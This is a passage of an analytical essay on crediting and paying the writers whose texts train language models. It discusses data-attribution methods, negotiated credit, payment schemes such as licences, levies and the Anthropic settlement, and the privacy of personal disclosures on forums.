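The leave-one-out scores add up to 1, although the model is worth 2. Nobody gets credit for the shared fact, yet the model would not know it if A and B were both left out. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that adding up documents' separate scores does not, in general, give the influence of the group. But *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a library of tracing software, says that the library's methods assume that removing a set of documents has roughly the same effect as the sum of removing each one. For A and B, that assumption predicts a loss of 0, but the true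 loss is 1.

Most of a web corpus is redundant in this way, so leave-one-out scores would be close to zero for nearly every writer and, as with Parfit's miners, a bad guide to whom to thank. Shapley values always add up to the total value. In the earlier toy calculation, paying each post only for the difference it made left 96 per cent of the value unassigned. Shapley's method would divide all of the value equally among the 100 billion posts, so each would get about 25 times as much.

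Shapley's rule has a strong claim to fairness. Wang, Mittal and colleagues explain in *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) that it is the only rule that satisfies a short set of conditions, including that equal contributors get equal scores and that the scores add up to the total. But the rule ignores who wrote first. If B copied the fact from A, each still gets 0.5. If A reposts it under another username, the value is split among three accounts, so A gets two thirds and B one third. Software that removes duplicates would often miss the repost if A paraphrased it. The scores also depend on V, which somebody has to choose. Ruth's post might earn a little on a test of replying kindly to worried relatives and nothing on a test of school chemistry.

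The exact calculation needs a separate model for every possible group of contributors, which means 8 models for three contributors and more models than there are atoms in the observable universe for 300. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* samples 64 random orders instead, but still requires training small stand-in models many times. Wang and colleagues avoid retraining by calculating each text's contribution at every step of a single training run. They add to a text's score whenever its gradient points the same way as the gradient for a test passage. The fastest version takes almost no extra time, and they tested it on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. They found that a training text still contributed substantially when the test passage was a complete rewrite of it, which text matching would miss.

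The shortcut is probably less fair, however. If the model trains on A's text before B's, it has already learned the fact by the time it reaches B's, so B's text reduces the error only a little. This would even out over many runs in random order, but a developer usually trains a large model only once, so whether A or B got more of the credit would depend on chance.

### How well tracing works on large models

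The standard test of a tracing method is to retrain a model on many different subsets of its data and see whether the method predicted the results. Quirke and colleagues did this 400 times for GPT-2's fine-tuning, a short extra stage of training. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, a method called MAGIC scored 0.98. It works backwards through the whole training run, so it needs the model's intermediate states as well as the finished model. Among methods that need less computation, SOURCE, which divides the run into a few segments, scored 0.39, and two kinds of influence function, EK-FAC and TrackStar, scored 0.26 and 0.18.

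Accurate tracing is also possible in models larger than GPT-2. Quirke and colleagues used MAGIC on a model with 7 billion parameters to find which of 130 million tokens had taught it biology relevant to weapons. Retraining without the tenth of those tokens that MAGIC ranked highest raised the model's error on the subject by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random tenth. But this was fine-tuning again, on far fewer tokens than a pretraining corpus contains.

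In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) developed TrackStar, a method for tracing a model's outputs to its training text. They applied it to an 8-billion-parameter model and its entire pretraining corpus of 160 billion tokens. For 51.5 per cent of the facts they tested, at least one of TrackStar's ten highest-ranked passages stated the fact, compared with 84.5 per cent for an ordinary keyword search. But when they trained the model a little more on the passages each method had picked, TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the right answer more than two and a half times as much as the keyword search's.

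The text that states a fact is often not the text that most affects whether the model produces it. When asked where Alemayehu Shumye died, the model correctly answered Addis Ababa, and the passage ranked most influential was a biography of a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. That biography may well have helped the model guess the city from the first name. But a reader who saw it cited as a source would think the system was broken, and the biographer might not expect credit for the answer.

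Sindlinger and colleagues tested the same thing under tighter control. They trained one model on a full corpus and another on a copy without the sentences that supported certain facts. For the facts that only the first model knew, they checked whether influence functions pointed to the removed sentences. At best, 35 per cent of the top ten results mentioned both halves of the fact, such as Paris and France, and for models trained on Wikipedia the figure was 26 per cent. Influence functions did much better on one point of grammar, reaching 86 per cent. These were small models, trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens, and Chang and colleagues found that the two kinds of evidence agree more closely as models grow.

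By the paper's figures, the model trained on all of Wikipedia got about 660 of the facts that the corpus supported right, and the model trained without the supporting sentences still got about 400 of them. The filter may have missed some of those sentences, and the test let the models choose from a list of answers. Still, a model can apparently infer many facts from text that never states them, and in those cases there is no single writer to name.

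Repetition causes trouble for the estimates as well as for the theory. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught models invented facts so that the researchers would know exactly which documents were responsible. When one document taught each fact, a method called TRAK recovered about 90 per cent of the right documents. When 50 differently worded documents taught each fact, TRAK recovered under 10 per cent, and another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70 to 45 per cent. Yu and colleagues found that the evidence was in a few words of each document, while the methods averaged over all the words. Scoring only the most relevant words, with a different measure of error, improved recovery by 35 to 72 percentage points, which suggests that better engineering can fix part of the problem.

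Cost is becoming less of an obstacle. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) reported results for models of up to 52 billion parameters, which the researchers kept smaller than the assistant they were studying because of the expense. TrackStar's index of its corpus took 87 terabytes. At the same rate, an index of the 13 trillion tokens that GPT-4 reportedly trained on would take about 7,000 terabytes, and computing it would require processing the whole corpus at least once more. A company that can train such a model can probably afford that, though a bigger model would need a more detailed index to be equally accurate. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) cut storage by up to 20 times and traced the 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus, the Swiss model whose developers honoured opt-outs. They covered 3.8 million fine-tuning examples, but not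 its pretraining corpus. *dattri-LLM* (2026) presents software that averages 3.2 times the speed of the fastest earlier libraries.

Tracing methods also disagree with one another. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 of them on the same documents. Methods that used gradients ranked the documents quite differently from methods that compared meanings or shared words. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supported their claim. For example, a developer sued by a newspaper could choose a method that showed little influence from the newspaper, and the newspaper could choose one that showed more.

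Tracing can already help a developer find which large group of documents led a model to learn something harmful, provided the developer can check the result by retraining. It isn't reliable enough to credit one person for one answer. Sindlinger and colleagues warn of unfair compensation and unwarranted blame if people rely on it too soon. Better tracing also wouldn't settle whether the developer should have used a text. Matlin and colleagues, who want developers to use these methods to choose training data, say that measuring a contested text's contribution never gives a developer permission to train on it.

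### Negotiating what to credit

If tracing can't establish who deserves credit, someone must decide what the credit is for. In *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (February 2026), Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues argue that the people involved should negotiate this case by case. Anna Rogers, a co-author, also worked on Sindlinger's controlled test.

Their procedure starts by identifying a particular use, such as checking facts or helping with fiction, and everyone with a stake in it: the creators, the users, and the publishers, platforms and AI companies in between. These groups then negotiate what credit should achieve. They won't want the same things. Academics may give their papers away but depend on citations for their careers, while a novelist may care more about being paid. Someone checking a fact may prefer a short answer, while the newspaper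 that reported it wants an exact quotation so that nobody misrepresents it. Finally, the groups agree on what to credit (a claim, a plot or a phrase, for example), on how to rank the sources, and on one or more of three grounds for credit. These would treat Ruth very differently:

| Ground for credit | What the developer needs | What Ruth would get |
|---|---|---|
| The output resembles the text | The corpus and an agreed measure of resemblance | Credit if an answer used a distinctive phrase of hers |
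| The text influenced the output | The corpus, the model and a reliable estimate of influence | Credit almost never |
| The developer used the text at all | A record of what is in the corpus | Credit |

Wührl and colleagues think crediting creators for any use of their work would be the easiest form of credit to provide if everyone cooperated. It would require open records and the creators' informed consent, but no tracing. They suggest it for datasets that are free to use with acknowledgement, such as Wikipedia's.

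When many sources qualify, they propose crediting distinctive material before commonplace material, and older texts before newer ones, so that nobody gains by making copies. The age rule deals with the second username in the Shapley example. It would still have credited the wrong source for the line about going on an adventure if the corpus contained the fan fiction but not the film script.

A deal in Denmark resembles the procedure they describe. An organisation that represents 99 per cent of the country's news industry agreed to let ProRata, an AI company, use its members' articles in a service that answers questions. The service looks up articles as it answers, so it can credit the ones it uses, and publishers control which articles are available to it. Wührl and colleagues acknowledge that the deal may not reflect the interests of individual journalists.

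They also accept that the outcome of a negotiation may depend on who has more power. Ruth would have nobody to negotiate for her. Negotiation is a good way to settle how a credit should look and which of two hundred sources should come first, since outsiders don't know what a trade's members value, but a poor way to settle whether a writer is owed any credit at all. If a developer promised to name its sources when it accepted a licence, it owes those writers credit even if they never organise.

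### Writers who would rather not be named

Kyi and colleagues interviewed 20 people who make a living from creative work (seven artists and designers, six writers and seven programmers) and found that some wanted credit if a model trained on their work, while others didn't. A creative writer in South Africa preferred to stay anonymous. "I don't think anyone would know who I am anyway," she said, though she expected famous writers to feel differently. A software engineer thought credit should go to her company, because it employed her and owned the code.

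Others feared what people might make from their work. Two designers didn't want their names attached to things they couldn't control. One, a product designer in France, said he would be furious if a far-right group created images with a model trained on his. The other, an industrial designer, compared the situation to that of the inventor of the Keurig coffee machine, who regretted inventing it when he saw how much waste it produced.

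The researchers recruited a small, fairly young group, with an average age of about 29, through their own contacts and a freelancing website, so the interviews don't show how common these views are. But they do show that a developer could do harm by naming people without their consent.

Much of the designers' worry is about where the credit appears. A name beside an offensive picture suggests that the person helped make it, and the reader can't tell that she was one of several million sources. A name in a public record of the corpus suggests much less, although a malicious reader could still misuse it. Creative Commons licences, including the one Wikipedia uses, address both problems by forbidding reusers to imply that the writer endorses the result and requiring them to remove her name, where practicable, if she asks. Developers could adopt both rules for everyone in the corpus, whatever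 the licence. They would then have a duty to offer credit, which the writer could decline.

### Crediting a pseudonymous poster

Most forum posts carry a username, and some people are known mainly by theirs. Someone who has written fan fiction under the same pseudonym for ten years has readers who know her by it, as Mary Ann Evans's readers knew her as George Eliot. The same is true of a programmer who has answered thousands of strangers' questions. Crediting the pseudonym gives such people the recognition they have earned, because their readers wouldn't recognize their legal names. To do this, a developer would have to keep usernames with the text, or in a separate record, instead of letting the cleaning software discard them.

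Ruth chose her username for the opposite reason, so that nobody would know who was writing. It probably leads to her other posts, and a neighbour who read enough of them could work out who she was and then who her brother was. Crediting "Ruth's username" beside an answer about alcohol and divorce would send strangers to the page where she gave her brother's first name and town. Leaving out the username would not remove the danger, because OLMoTrace can show up to 500 tokens around a match, far more than Ruth's whole post, and often a link to the original page. Liu and colleagues list the exposure of personal information among the tool's problems, and Ruth would be worse off if the tracing worked perfectly than if it failed.

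A developer could name the forum instead. This would credit the carers together, which suits a forum where much of the value is in the replies, and it would credit the moderators too. But the company that owns the forum would get most of the benefit, and some members might not want strangers arriving. Or the developer could send members a private message through the forum, thanking them for the posts it had used.

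The forum could also ask its members about credit when it asks about training. It would keep usernames out of any public record unless the account holder chose to appear, and her login would prove that the posts were hers. If the forum has closed, nobody can ask them, and the safest credit names only the site. Ruth's brother still has no say, and naming him as a source would be the disclosure he would most want to prevent.

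## Payment: how much, to whom and by what scheme

A developer could name Ruth's forum in a public record at almost no cost. Paying the people who wrote there is harder, because the developer has to decide how much to pay and find a way to get the money to them.

The payment could be based on the cost of having the text written again, the price buyers pay for similar text, the text's contribution to the model, or the income the writer has lost to AI. A novelist and a forum poster would receive very different amounts under each measure, and each measure suits a different reason for paying.

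### The cost of writing it again

*The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates what a developer would pay in wages if it hired people to write its corpus from scratch. To keep the estimate low, the paper assumes that workers type 30 words a minute without pausing to think and earn $3.85 an hour, the median of the legal minimum wages in 167 countries.

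cost per word = $3.85 ÷ (30 × 60) ≈ 0.21 cents

At that rate, a 70,000-word novel would cost about $150, a 200-word forum post about 43 cents, and Ruth's hundred words about 21 cents. The 10 trillion words that GPT-4 reportedly trained on would cost about $21 billion.

These figures are far below what writing costs. By this method the 40 million words of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* are worth about $86,000, but its publisher spent $32 million on the fifteenth edition before printing, nearly 400 times as much. Kandpal and Raffel note that at 30 words a minute their own paper would have taken two hours to write, and that it took much longer.

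They then compared the cost of the text with the cost of training for 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. Training costs covered chips, electricity and, for some models, staff. The text came out more expensive for every model, typically 10 to 1,000 times as expensive as the training. The ratio was 300 for GPT-4 and 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was unusually cheap to train.

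This is good evidence that a corpus takes much more labour to produce than the software, but weaker evidence of what developers owe. Kandpal and Raffel give a counterexample themselves: an engineer reads a blog post about a programming language, uses it to speed up her company's software, and gets a raise. She owes the blogger nothing, however long the post took to write. Replacement cost can be used to measure a debt only if the debt exists for some other reason, such as a broken understanding about how people would use the text.

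Paying by replacement cost also means paying the same for a word of spam as for a word of poetry, and the amount depends on when the cost is measured. A current model can write a million ordinary words for a few dollars, so most web text would now be cheap to replace. But it became cheap because developers had already trained on the originals, and their success in using that text shouldn't reduce what they owe for it. If replacement cost is the basis, the fair figure is the cost when the developer first needed the text and no machine could supply it.

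Kandpal and Raffel compared the cost of ten organisations' training text with their annual revenue. The cost exceeded 10 per cent of revenue for eight of them and all of it for three. The largest companies have grown a good deal since then. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). A corpus of 10 trillion words would cost 43 per cent of that. But a company can train many models on the same text, and if it spread the bill over five years it would pay less than 9 per cent of revenue a year, which is expensive but not absurd for a company of that size. A corpus ten times as large would cost more than four years' revenue, and no developer could afford the bill at a realistic wage.

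### What buyers pay

Reddit already sells AI companies access to its users' posts, and reports the income under "other revenue", together with some smaller items. *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* (Rijo, 2026) puts other revenue at $48 million for the third quarter of 2026, up 35 per cent in a year, out of total revenue of $895 million. Divided equally among Reddit's 130.3 million daily users, that $48 million would have come to about 37 cents each for the quarter.

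Book licences cost more. In November 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered some of its non-fiction authors $2,500 each to let a technology company train on a book for three years, and kept the same amount for itself. The total of $5,000 a title is over thirty times the replacement cost of a novel. Magazine and academic publishers, including The Atlantic, Vox Media and Wiley, have also sold licences.

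Market prices can't settle what a developer owes, even though real buyers agreed to them, because they depend on what the developer can get for free. Street parking is free until a town charges for it, but the spaces still have value. If courts let developers train on public text without permission, a licence is worth only what it adds, such as a reliable feed of new posts, while the price of the same archive rises if courts forbid such training. Market prices reflect bargaining power under the current rules, and the dispute is about what the rules should be.

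A market also needs sales that are worth more than they cost to negotiate. A developer can negotiate with Reddit, but the lawyers for a deal with Ruth would cost more than her post is worth on any valuation. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) warns that a series of negotiations like the one with Reddit may leave out many independent creators.

### What the text contributed

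Paying each writer according to her contribution sounds fairest, but it requires a way to measure that contribution. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) proposes one for copyright owners. When a model produces something for a paying user, the developer sets aside part of the revenue and divides it among the owners by Shapley value, the average of what each owner's work adds across all the groups it could join. A group's worth is measured by how likely a model trained only on that group's work would be to produce the same output. An owner whose paintings made a generated landscape much more likely would get most of the royalty for that landscape. In the paper's experiments with artworks, the method identified the most relevant sources.

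The scheme might divide money between four newspaper groups, since the developer would need only 16 models, but it could not do so for a billion writers.

A cruder royalty is easier to run. Kandpal and Raffel suggest giving contributors a percentage of revenue, so that a developer pays as it earns and writers gain if the model does well. If OpenAI paid out a tenth of its $50 billion annual revenue, shared equally by word over a corpus of 10 trillion words, each word would earn a twentieth of a cent a year. Ruth would get 5 cents and a novelist $35, but someone who had written two million words of programming advice on forums over ten years, about 550 words a day, would get $1,000 every year. Today's corpora are probably larger, so the real shares would be smaller. Still, the payments would not be tiny for everyone who writes unpaid online, and some of the most useful text on the web comes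 from people like that programmer.

### What the writer has lost

In *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans assumes that developers can't negotiate with everyone whose writing is in a corpus, and that nobody knows beforehand whose income a model will damage. He would therefore let developers train on everything, then make them compensate the people who turn out to lose a lot.

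In the mathematical model, which Gans set out in a 2024 working paper, each work has a number ρ (rho) between 0 and 1. It is the chance that someone who uses the AI product can get the content of the work from it without buying the work. A writer's profit falls in proportion, and the rule is:

payment = ρ × profit without AI, if ρ is at least the threshold Γ; otherwise nothing

Suppose two writers would each have earned $40,000 a year, and the threshold for payment is 0.1, measured against ρ, the share of income a writer loses to the model. For a writer of travel guides, ρ is 0.3, because people ask a chatbot where to eat in Lisbon. She loses $12,000 and the developer pays her $12,000. For a poet, ρ is 0.05, so she loses $2,000 and gets nothing. The threshold avoids the expense of small claims, and Gans would set it as low as the developer's finances allow. At a threshold of zero, writers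 would have as much reason to write as under full copyright, and developers could still use all the text.

Gans also compares simpler rules. If the only choice is between banning unlicensed training and allowing it free of charge, free training is better for society when

γ > E² ÷ 2(1 − E)

where γ (gamma) measures how much the writing helps to train the AI, and E is the average harm, the expected value of ρ. If the average harm is 0.2, γ only has to exceed 0.025. If it is 0.5, γ has to exceed 0.25. Payment afterwards does better than free training at any threshold short of 1, provided the developer can pay the damages and stay in business. Gans thinks the same reasoning explains why nobody regulates a person who reads business books and sells summaries of them. The harm one reader can do is too small.

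The difficulty is measuring ρ. A travel writer whose sales drop by 30 per cent would have to show that chatbots caused the drop, rather than video sites or a bad year for tourism, and then work out which of several developers should pay. Gans acknowledges that calculating damages may be costly. He also counts only the harm from people getting a particular work's content from the AI instead of buying it. A translator who loses commissions to AI, but not sales of her old translations, would probably have no claim. If the rule covered her, it would be hard to explain why the weavers displaced by power looms were not entitled to compensation too.

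Ruth would make no profit without AI, so any share of that profit would be zero. Her forum could have a claim if carers started asking chatbots the questions they used to ask each other and its advertising income fell. Under a rule based on lost income, the company that runs the forum would then receive payment for the loss of conversations its members had written.

### The schemes, and what a forum poster would get

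Many of the schemes on offer can use more than one of these bases. They differ mainly in who collects the money and who can claim it:

| Scheme | How the money moves | What Ruth would get |
|---|---|---|
| Platform licence | The developer pays the host for access to its archive | Nothing, unless the host chooses to share |
| Direct licence | The developer, often through a publisher, offers the writer a fee for a fixed term | Nothing, because nobody would draw up a contract for a hundred words |
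| Court settlement | The developer pays a fund, and an administrator pays people who prove a claim | Nothing under the conditions courts have set so far |
| Contributor fund | A platform that sells data or AI products gives contributors part of the income | Cents, if the forum set up a fund |
| Collective licence | A society licenses its members' work in one package and divides the fees | Nothing, unless forum writers had a society |
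| Statutory licence | The law itself permits training and fixes a fee | Possibly something, if the law counted forum posts |
| Levy | The state charges developers, and a society or public fund spends the money | No cheque, but perhaps a better-funded forum |
| Learnright | Each writer gets a legal right over training on her work, which she can sell | A right that the forum's terms would probably take from her |
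| Royalty by Shapley value | The developer shares revenue by measured contribution | Cents a year at most |
| Compensation for loss | The developer pays writers whose losses pass a threshold | Nothing |

Shutterstock, a stock photo company, runs the best-known contributor fund. It licenses its pictures to AI developers, sells its own image generator, and gives its photographers part of the income. This works because it already has an account and a payment method for each photographer. Reddit also has an account for each user, but its users agree to training as a condition of posting, so it doesn't need to offer them a share.

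Collective licences come from the music business. A café that plays recorded music buys one licence from a collecting society, which pays songwriters according to estimates of what gets played. Authors' societies do the same for photocopying. They know their members and their members' published works, so they could probably start paying novelists and journalists fairly quickly. Some Nordic countries extend such licences to people who never joined, unless they object. An extended licence could legally cover Ruth's post, but the society would still have no record of her. Gans cites the economist Stanley Besen, who thinks that collecting societies suit the volume of text involved and that governments would have to establish them.

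A levy can be collected without working out who contributed what. Many European countries already charge one on devices that can copy music and films, on the assumption that some will be used for that, and pass the money to rights holders. A levy on AI companies could take a percentage of revenue. Governments could spend some of it on people whom no licence would reach, including the illustrator who never put a picture online, and some on libraries, local news and the running costs of forums like Ruth's. Such spending fits the view of writing as a common inheritance better than it answers a novelist's complaint that a company used her book, since she could reasonably say that a grant to a library doesn't pay her.

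The learnright gives individuals the most in theory, since everyone who writes would hold one. But Reddit's terms already show that a host would add a sentence in which users hand over the new right along with the old ones, and the host would collect the licence fees as it does now.

### The Anthropic settlement

The largest payment to writers so far came from the piracy claim in the Anthropic case. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, and the court gave final approval on 20 July 2026, according to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website. The Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* explains that the judge certified the class only for piracy. The claim concerns copies that Anthropic downloaded in 2021 and 2022 from two pirate collections, LibGen and PiLiMi. On the judge's reasoning, Anthropic would have owed the authors nothing more if it had bought one copy of each book.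 The settlement is therefore weak evidence of what training is worth.

The sum for each title follows from simple arithmetic, which Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reproduces:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Settlement fund | $1,500,000,000 |
| Lawyers' fees | −$101,561,111 |
| Lawyers' expenses | −$2,635,197 |
| Reserve for administration | −$18,220,000 |
| Awards to the three authors who brought the case | −$45,000 |
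| Left for claimants | $1,377,538,692 |
| Divided by 440,490 claimed works | $3,127 a work |

Every title gets the same amount, whether it is a bestseller or a monograph that sold 300 copies. Equal payment is rough, but it avoids arguments about how much each title contributed. The first instalment of $2,203.56 was due in the week of 23 November 2026, and the rest should follow once Anthropic has paid in the remaining money. Claims disputed between author and publisher will take longer.

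The settlement is a useful test of whether paying very many writers is practical. Claimants came forward for 91.3 per cent of the 482,460 eligible works, compared with about 10 per cent in a typical class action. Fees, expenses and administration took about 8 per cent of the fund. This was possible because books have titles, registered owners and standard numbers. The administrative reserve alone comes to $41 a work, nearly 200 times the 21 cents that Ruth's post would cost to replace.

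The conditions excluded many book authors as well. A book needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent number. Its copyright also had to be registered with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic's download or within three months of publication. Anthropic had taken millions of pirated files, and most led to no payment. Some authors missed out because their publisher had promised to register the book and never did. The Authors Guild praises Macmillan for offering to make up its authors' losses.

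When a publisher still holds the rights, the default for trade and university press books is an even split between publisher and author. Writer Beware, a blog that warns authors about bad deals, notes that Bloomsbury has 14,087 titles on the list and could receive about $21 million. The split follows a common clause in publishing contracts, but authors complained that publishers had lost much less than authors had. Publishers do lose sales to piracy, but the case for giving them half is much weaker if the money is meant to address the authors' larger grievance, that a model trained on their books may take their readers.

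Most of the coverage treated the money as payment for that grievance anyway. Veltman (2026) reported in *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* that some authors thought $3,100 a title was small compensation for what they see as a continuing threat. They are right that it doesn't address the threat, since a fixed sum for past downloads doesn't cover future models. A class member who objected to the exclusion of unregistered books has filed an appeal. Two law firms that represented publishers have appealed over fees, and another firm has filed a separate fee appeal.

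### What legislatures have done

Lawmakers have not yet turned any of these ideas into a general right to payment. On 10 March 2026 the European Parliament passed a resolution on copyright and generative AI that called for compensating creators and letting them opt out. The resolution isn't binding, and only the European Commission can propose an EU law. European bodies have also considered a statutory licence, as *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* notes. Australia had still not published its promised legislation in early November. The learnright remains an academic proposal. For now, a writer who wants money has to rely on a contract, voluntary payments from a platform or a lawsuit.

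### When payment speeds up displacement

Writers may lose readers even under a scheme that pays them well. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a platform that, like Shutterstock or Adobe Stock, sells both people's work and an AI service trained on it.

The model has two creators, a stronger and a weaker one, at opposite ends of a line. Buyers are spread evenly between them, and the further a buyer is from a creator's style, the less she values that creator's work. The AI service can match any buyer's taste exactly. Its quality depends on its starting ability plus half the quality of each creator whose work it trained on. The platform sets one price for human work and another for AI work, and pays the creator a fixed share of each sale of her work. A creator stays only if her income covers her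 costs. If she leaves, the platform can no longer train on her work.

Luo and colleagues compare two rules. Under one, training is a condition of using the platform and creators earn only from their own sales. Under the other, creators may refuse, and those who agree split a share of the AI revenue equally. In the example that the paper uses for its charts, the creators' qualities are 0.7 and 0.4 and they get 30 per cent of revenue. Putting those values into the paper's formulas gives the results below, where 100 is the weaker creator's income before AI:

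| | Before AI | AI, creators unpaid for training | AI, creators paid for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who choose the stronger creator | 42.5% | 34.9% | 7.5% |
| Buyers who choose the weaker creator | 12.5% | 4.9% | 0% |
| Buyers who choose AI | none | 60.2% | 92.5% |
| Buyers who choose neither | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| Stronger creator's income | 340 | 356 | 876 |
| Weaker creator's income | 100 | 50 | 740 |

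In this example, paying creators a share of the AI revenue multiplies the weaker creator's income by nearly fifteen but leaves her with no customers for her own work. When she earns only from selling her work, the platform has to keep the price of human work low enough that she sells some, or she will leave and take her training data with her. Once she gets a share of the AI revenue, she will stay anyway, so the platform raises the price of human work by 78 per cent. More buyers then turn to AI, although it is no better or cheaper than before, and the platform can charge them everything they are willing to pay for it.

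The difference grows as AI improves. Without payment, human sales hold steady because the platform still has to keep the weaker creator from leaving. With payment, human sales fall until AI has the whole market, while both creators earn more and more for supplying data. Buyers are worse off, but the total benefit to buyers, creators and the platform goes up. In the example, the platform's profit is about 9 per cent lower when it pays, so it would pay only if a law required it.

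Some of this still holds under different assumptions. If buyers find the AI awkward to use, the effect weakens, and past a certain point the weaker creator gets some customers back. If the platform pays creators by contribution instead of equally, and the weaker creator's work contributes very little, her share may no longer cover her costs.

For writing, the model's most important assumption is that a creator who leaves takes her data with her. Luo and colleagues say this suits licences that need renewing and creators who keep producing new work, but fits less well if the platform can keep the data it already has. A developer that downloaded a novel in 2021 has no reason to protect the novelist's sales whether or not it pays her, so without payment she may lose both readers and money. The model therefore doesn't justify leaving novelists unpaid, but it gives a platform's contributors a reason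 to ask what else will change when the payments start.

It also separates two things that writers want, income and readers. A copywriter who needs the income might happily take the 740. Many of the novelists and poets Gero and colleagues interviewed wanted people to read their work, and a cheque for helping to train the model that replaced her would be little consolation to a writer like that. Luo and colleagues similarly distinguish between protecting creators' income and protecting demand for their work.

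### Small sums, large companies and middlemen

Payments too small to send to individuals can still be worth collecting for their communities. The most common objection to paying everyone is that the sums are too small to bother with, which is true for Ruth. Sending her 21 cents would cost more than 21 cents, and she might find it insulting. But at the royalty example's rate of a twentieth of a cent a word, a carers' forum with 50 million words would earn $25,000 a year, enough to pay for its servers and perhaps a part-time moderator. Ruth would benefit more from that than from her 5 cents. A scheme could pay individuals above some minimum, which would include the prolific programmer, and pool the rest for each community.

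Another objection is that payment would entrench the companies that can already afford it. The strength of this objection depends almost entirely on when payment is due. Apertus, the Swiss universities' model, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11.5 trillion words. At Kandpal and Raffel's minimum wage, those words would have cost about $25 billion, and no university could have built the model. A royalty on revenue would have cost the Swiss team little or nothing. Licence fees agreed in advance have a milder form of the same problem as replacement cost, because a start-up has to pay them before it has a customer.

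A royalty on AI revenue would need a legal definition of that revenue that covers advertising, because a company that builds a model into its search engine and gives it away can say that the model earns nothing. Small developers can train more cheaply on text in the public domain or under licences that allow free reuse. Kandpal and Raffel mention several such collections, of hundreds of billions to trillions of words, and suggest that the writers' broad permission lessens the duty to pay. This seems right where a licence requires nothing in return, but it is less clear where a licence requires credit and the developer doesn't give it.

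The objection about middlemen is the hardest to answer because so much evidence supports it. Publishers stand to collect about half of the money for many titles in the Anthropic settlement, HarperCollins took half of its licence fee, and Reddit keeps what developers pay for its users' posts. If writers could sign over a new right to payment, that money would also go to hosts and publishers, since they write the contracts. Under European law, a performer who transfers to a film producer the right to rent out copies of a film keeps a claim to fair payment for the rentals, and no contract can make her give it up. Legislators could attach the same protection to payment for training.

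Such a protection would help a novelist at once, because her publisher and her collecting society know who she is. For forum posters, someone would still have to match the text to a person. Kandpal and Raffel point out that few web pages carry the author's name in machine-readable form, and that a name isn't enough to send anybody money. The forum's operator is better placed than the developer, because it has a record of which account each post came from and can usually reach the account's owner. A law could require hosts that sell their archives to pay their members a fixed share of the price. When the shares are too small to pay out, the members could vote on how to spend the money.

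## Personal disclosures in training data: forum confessions and other private matters

Payment would not help a writer whose main worry is that a model might reveal a secret. Suppose a man called Owen posts on an addiction support forum under a username he uses nowhere else. He writes that for a year he has been taking far more painkillers than his doctor prescribes, and that his wife doesn't know. It got worse in April, when his sister learned she has Huntington's disease, an inherited and fatal brain disorder. She runs the only bakery in a small harbour town, which he names, and he can't see how she will keep it open. He ends with an email address for anyone who would rather write to him privately.

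Owen gives no surname, but most people in the town would know at once who the baker is. Anyone who identifies her learns not only her diagnosis but also that Owen and any children she has may carry Huntington's, because a parent with the disease has a one in two chance of passing it on to each child.

### How a public post can still be private

According to the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, every setting has norms about how information should move, and breaking those norms violates privacy. A doctor may describe a patient's symptoms to a specialist but not to the patient's employer, although the facts are the same. Nissenbaum therefore rejects the view that Owen gave up his privacy when he published the post and that a developer that copies it learns nothing he hadn't already given away.

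The theory describes any movement of information by five parameters: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which the recipient may pass it on. A change in any of them can violate a norm. For Owen's post, they change like this:

| | On the forum | In the crawl | In the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Owen, his sister and, by implication, her children | The same people | The same people, if anything about them survives training |
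| Sender | Owen | The forum's server, then a web archive | The developer, through the model |
| Recipient | Members, and strangers who find the page | Any organisation that downloads the archive | Anyone who uses the model |
| Kind of information | A request for help | A block of text, often without the username | Mostly general patterns, occasionally a detail |
| Terms of passing on | Members reply, but don't carry stories outside | Anyone may copy it unless robots.txt says otherwise | The developer's terms of use, which Owen has never seen |

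The biggest changes are in who receives the post and on what terms. Owen knew that strangers could read the forum, but he could expect few of them to, apart from people in similar trouble. Legal scholars call this practical obscurity. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) reviews work by these scholars, who argue that scrapers destroy this protection by gathering scattered pages in one place.

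Under Nissenbaum's theory, a new use of information that breaks a setting's norms is presumptively wrong, but it can be justified if it serves the setting's purposes better than the old norms did.

### What people who post expect

Forum members' expectations are evidence of the norms, but much of the research concerns uses of their posts other than training. *Measuring, Modeling, and Helping People Account for Privacy Risks in Online Self-Disclosures* (Krsek, Kabra and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of 21 Reddit users, who ran a program that highlighted personal details in two of their own posts. The users agreed with 58 per cent of the highlights but altered only 15 per cent of the highlighted passages. They rated the details they kept as especially important to the meaning. Some people already disguise their age, gender or location when they post. Participants wanted the program to flag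 disclosures it missed, including those about addiction.

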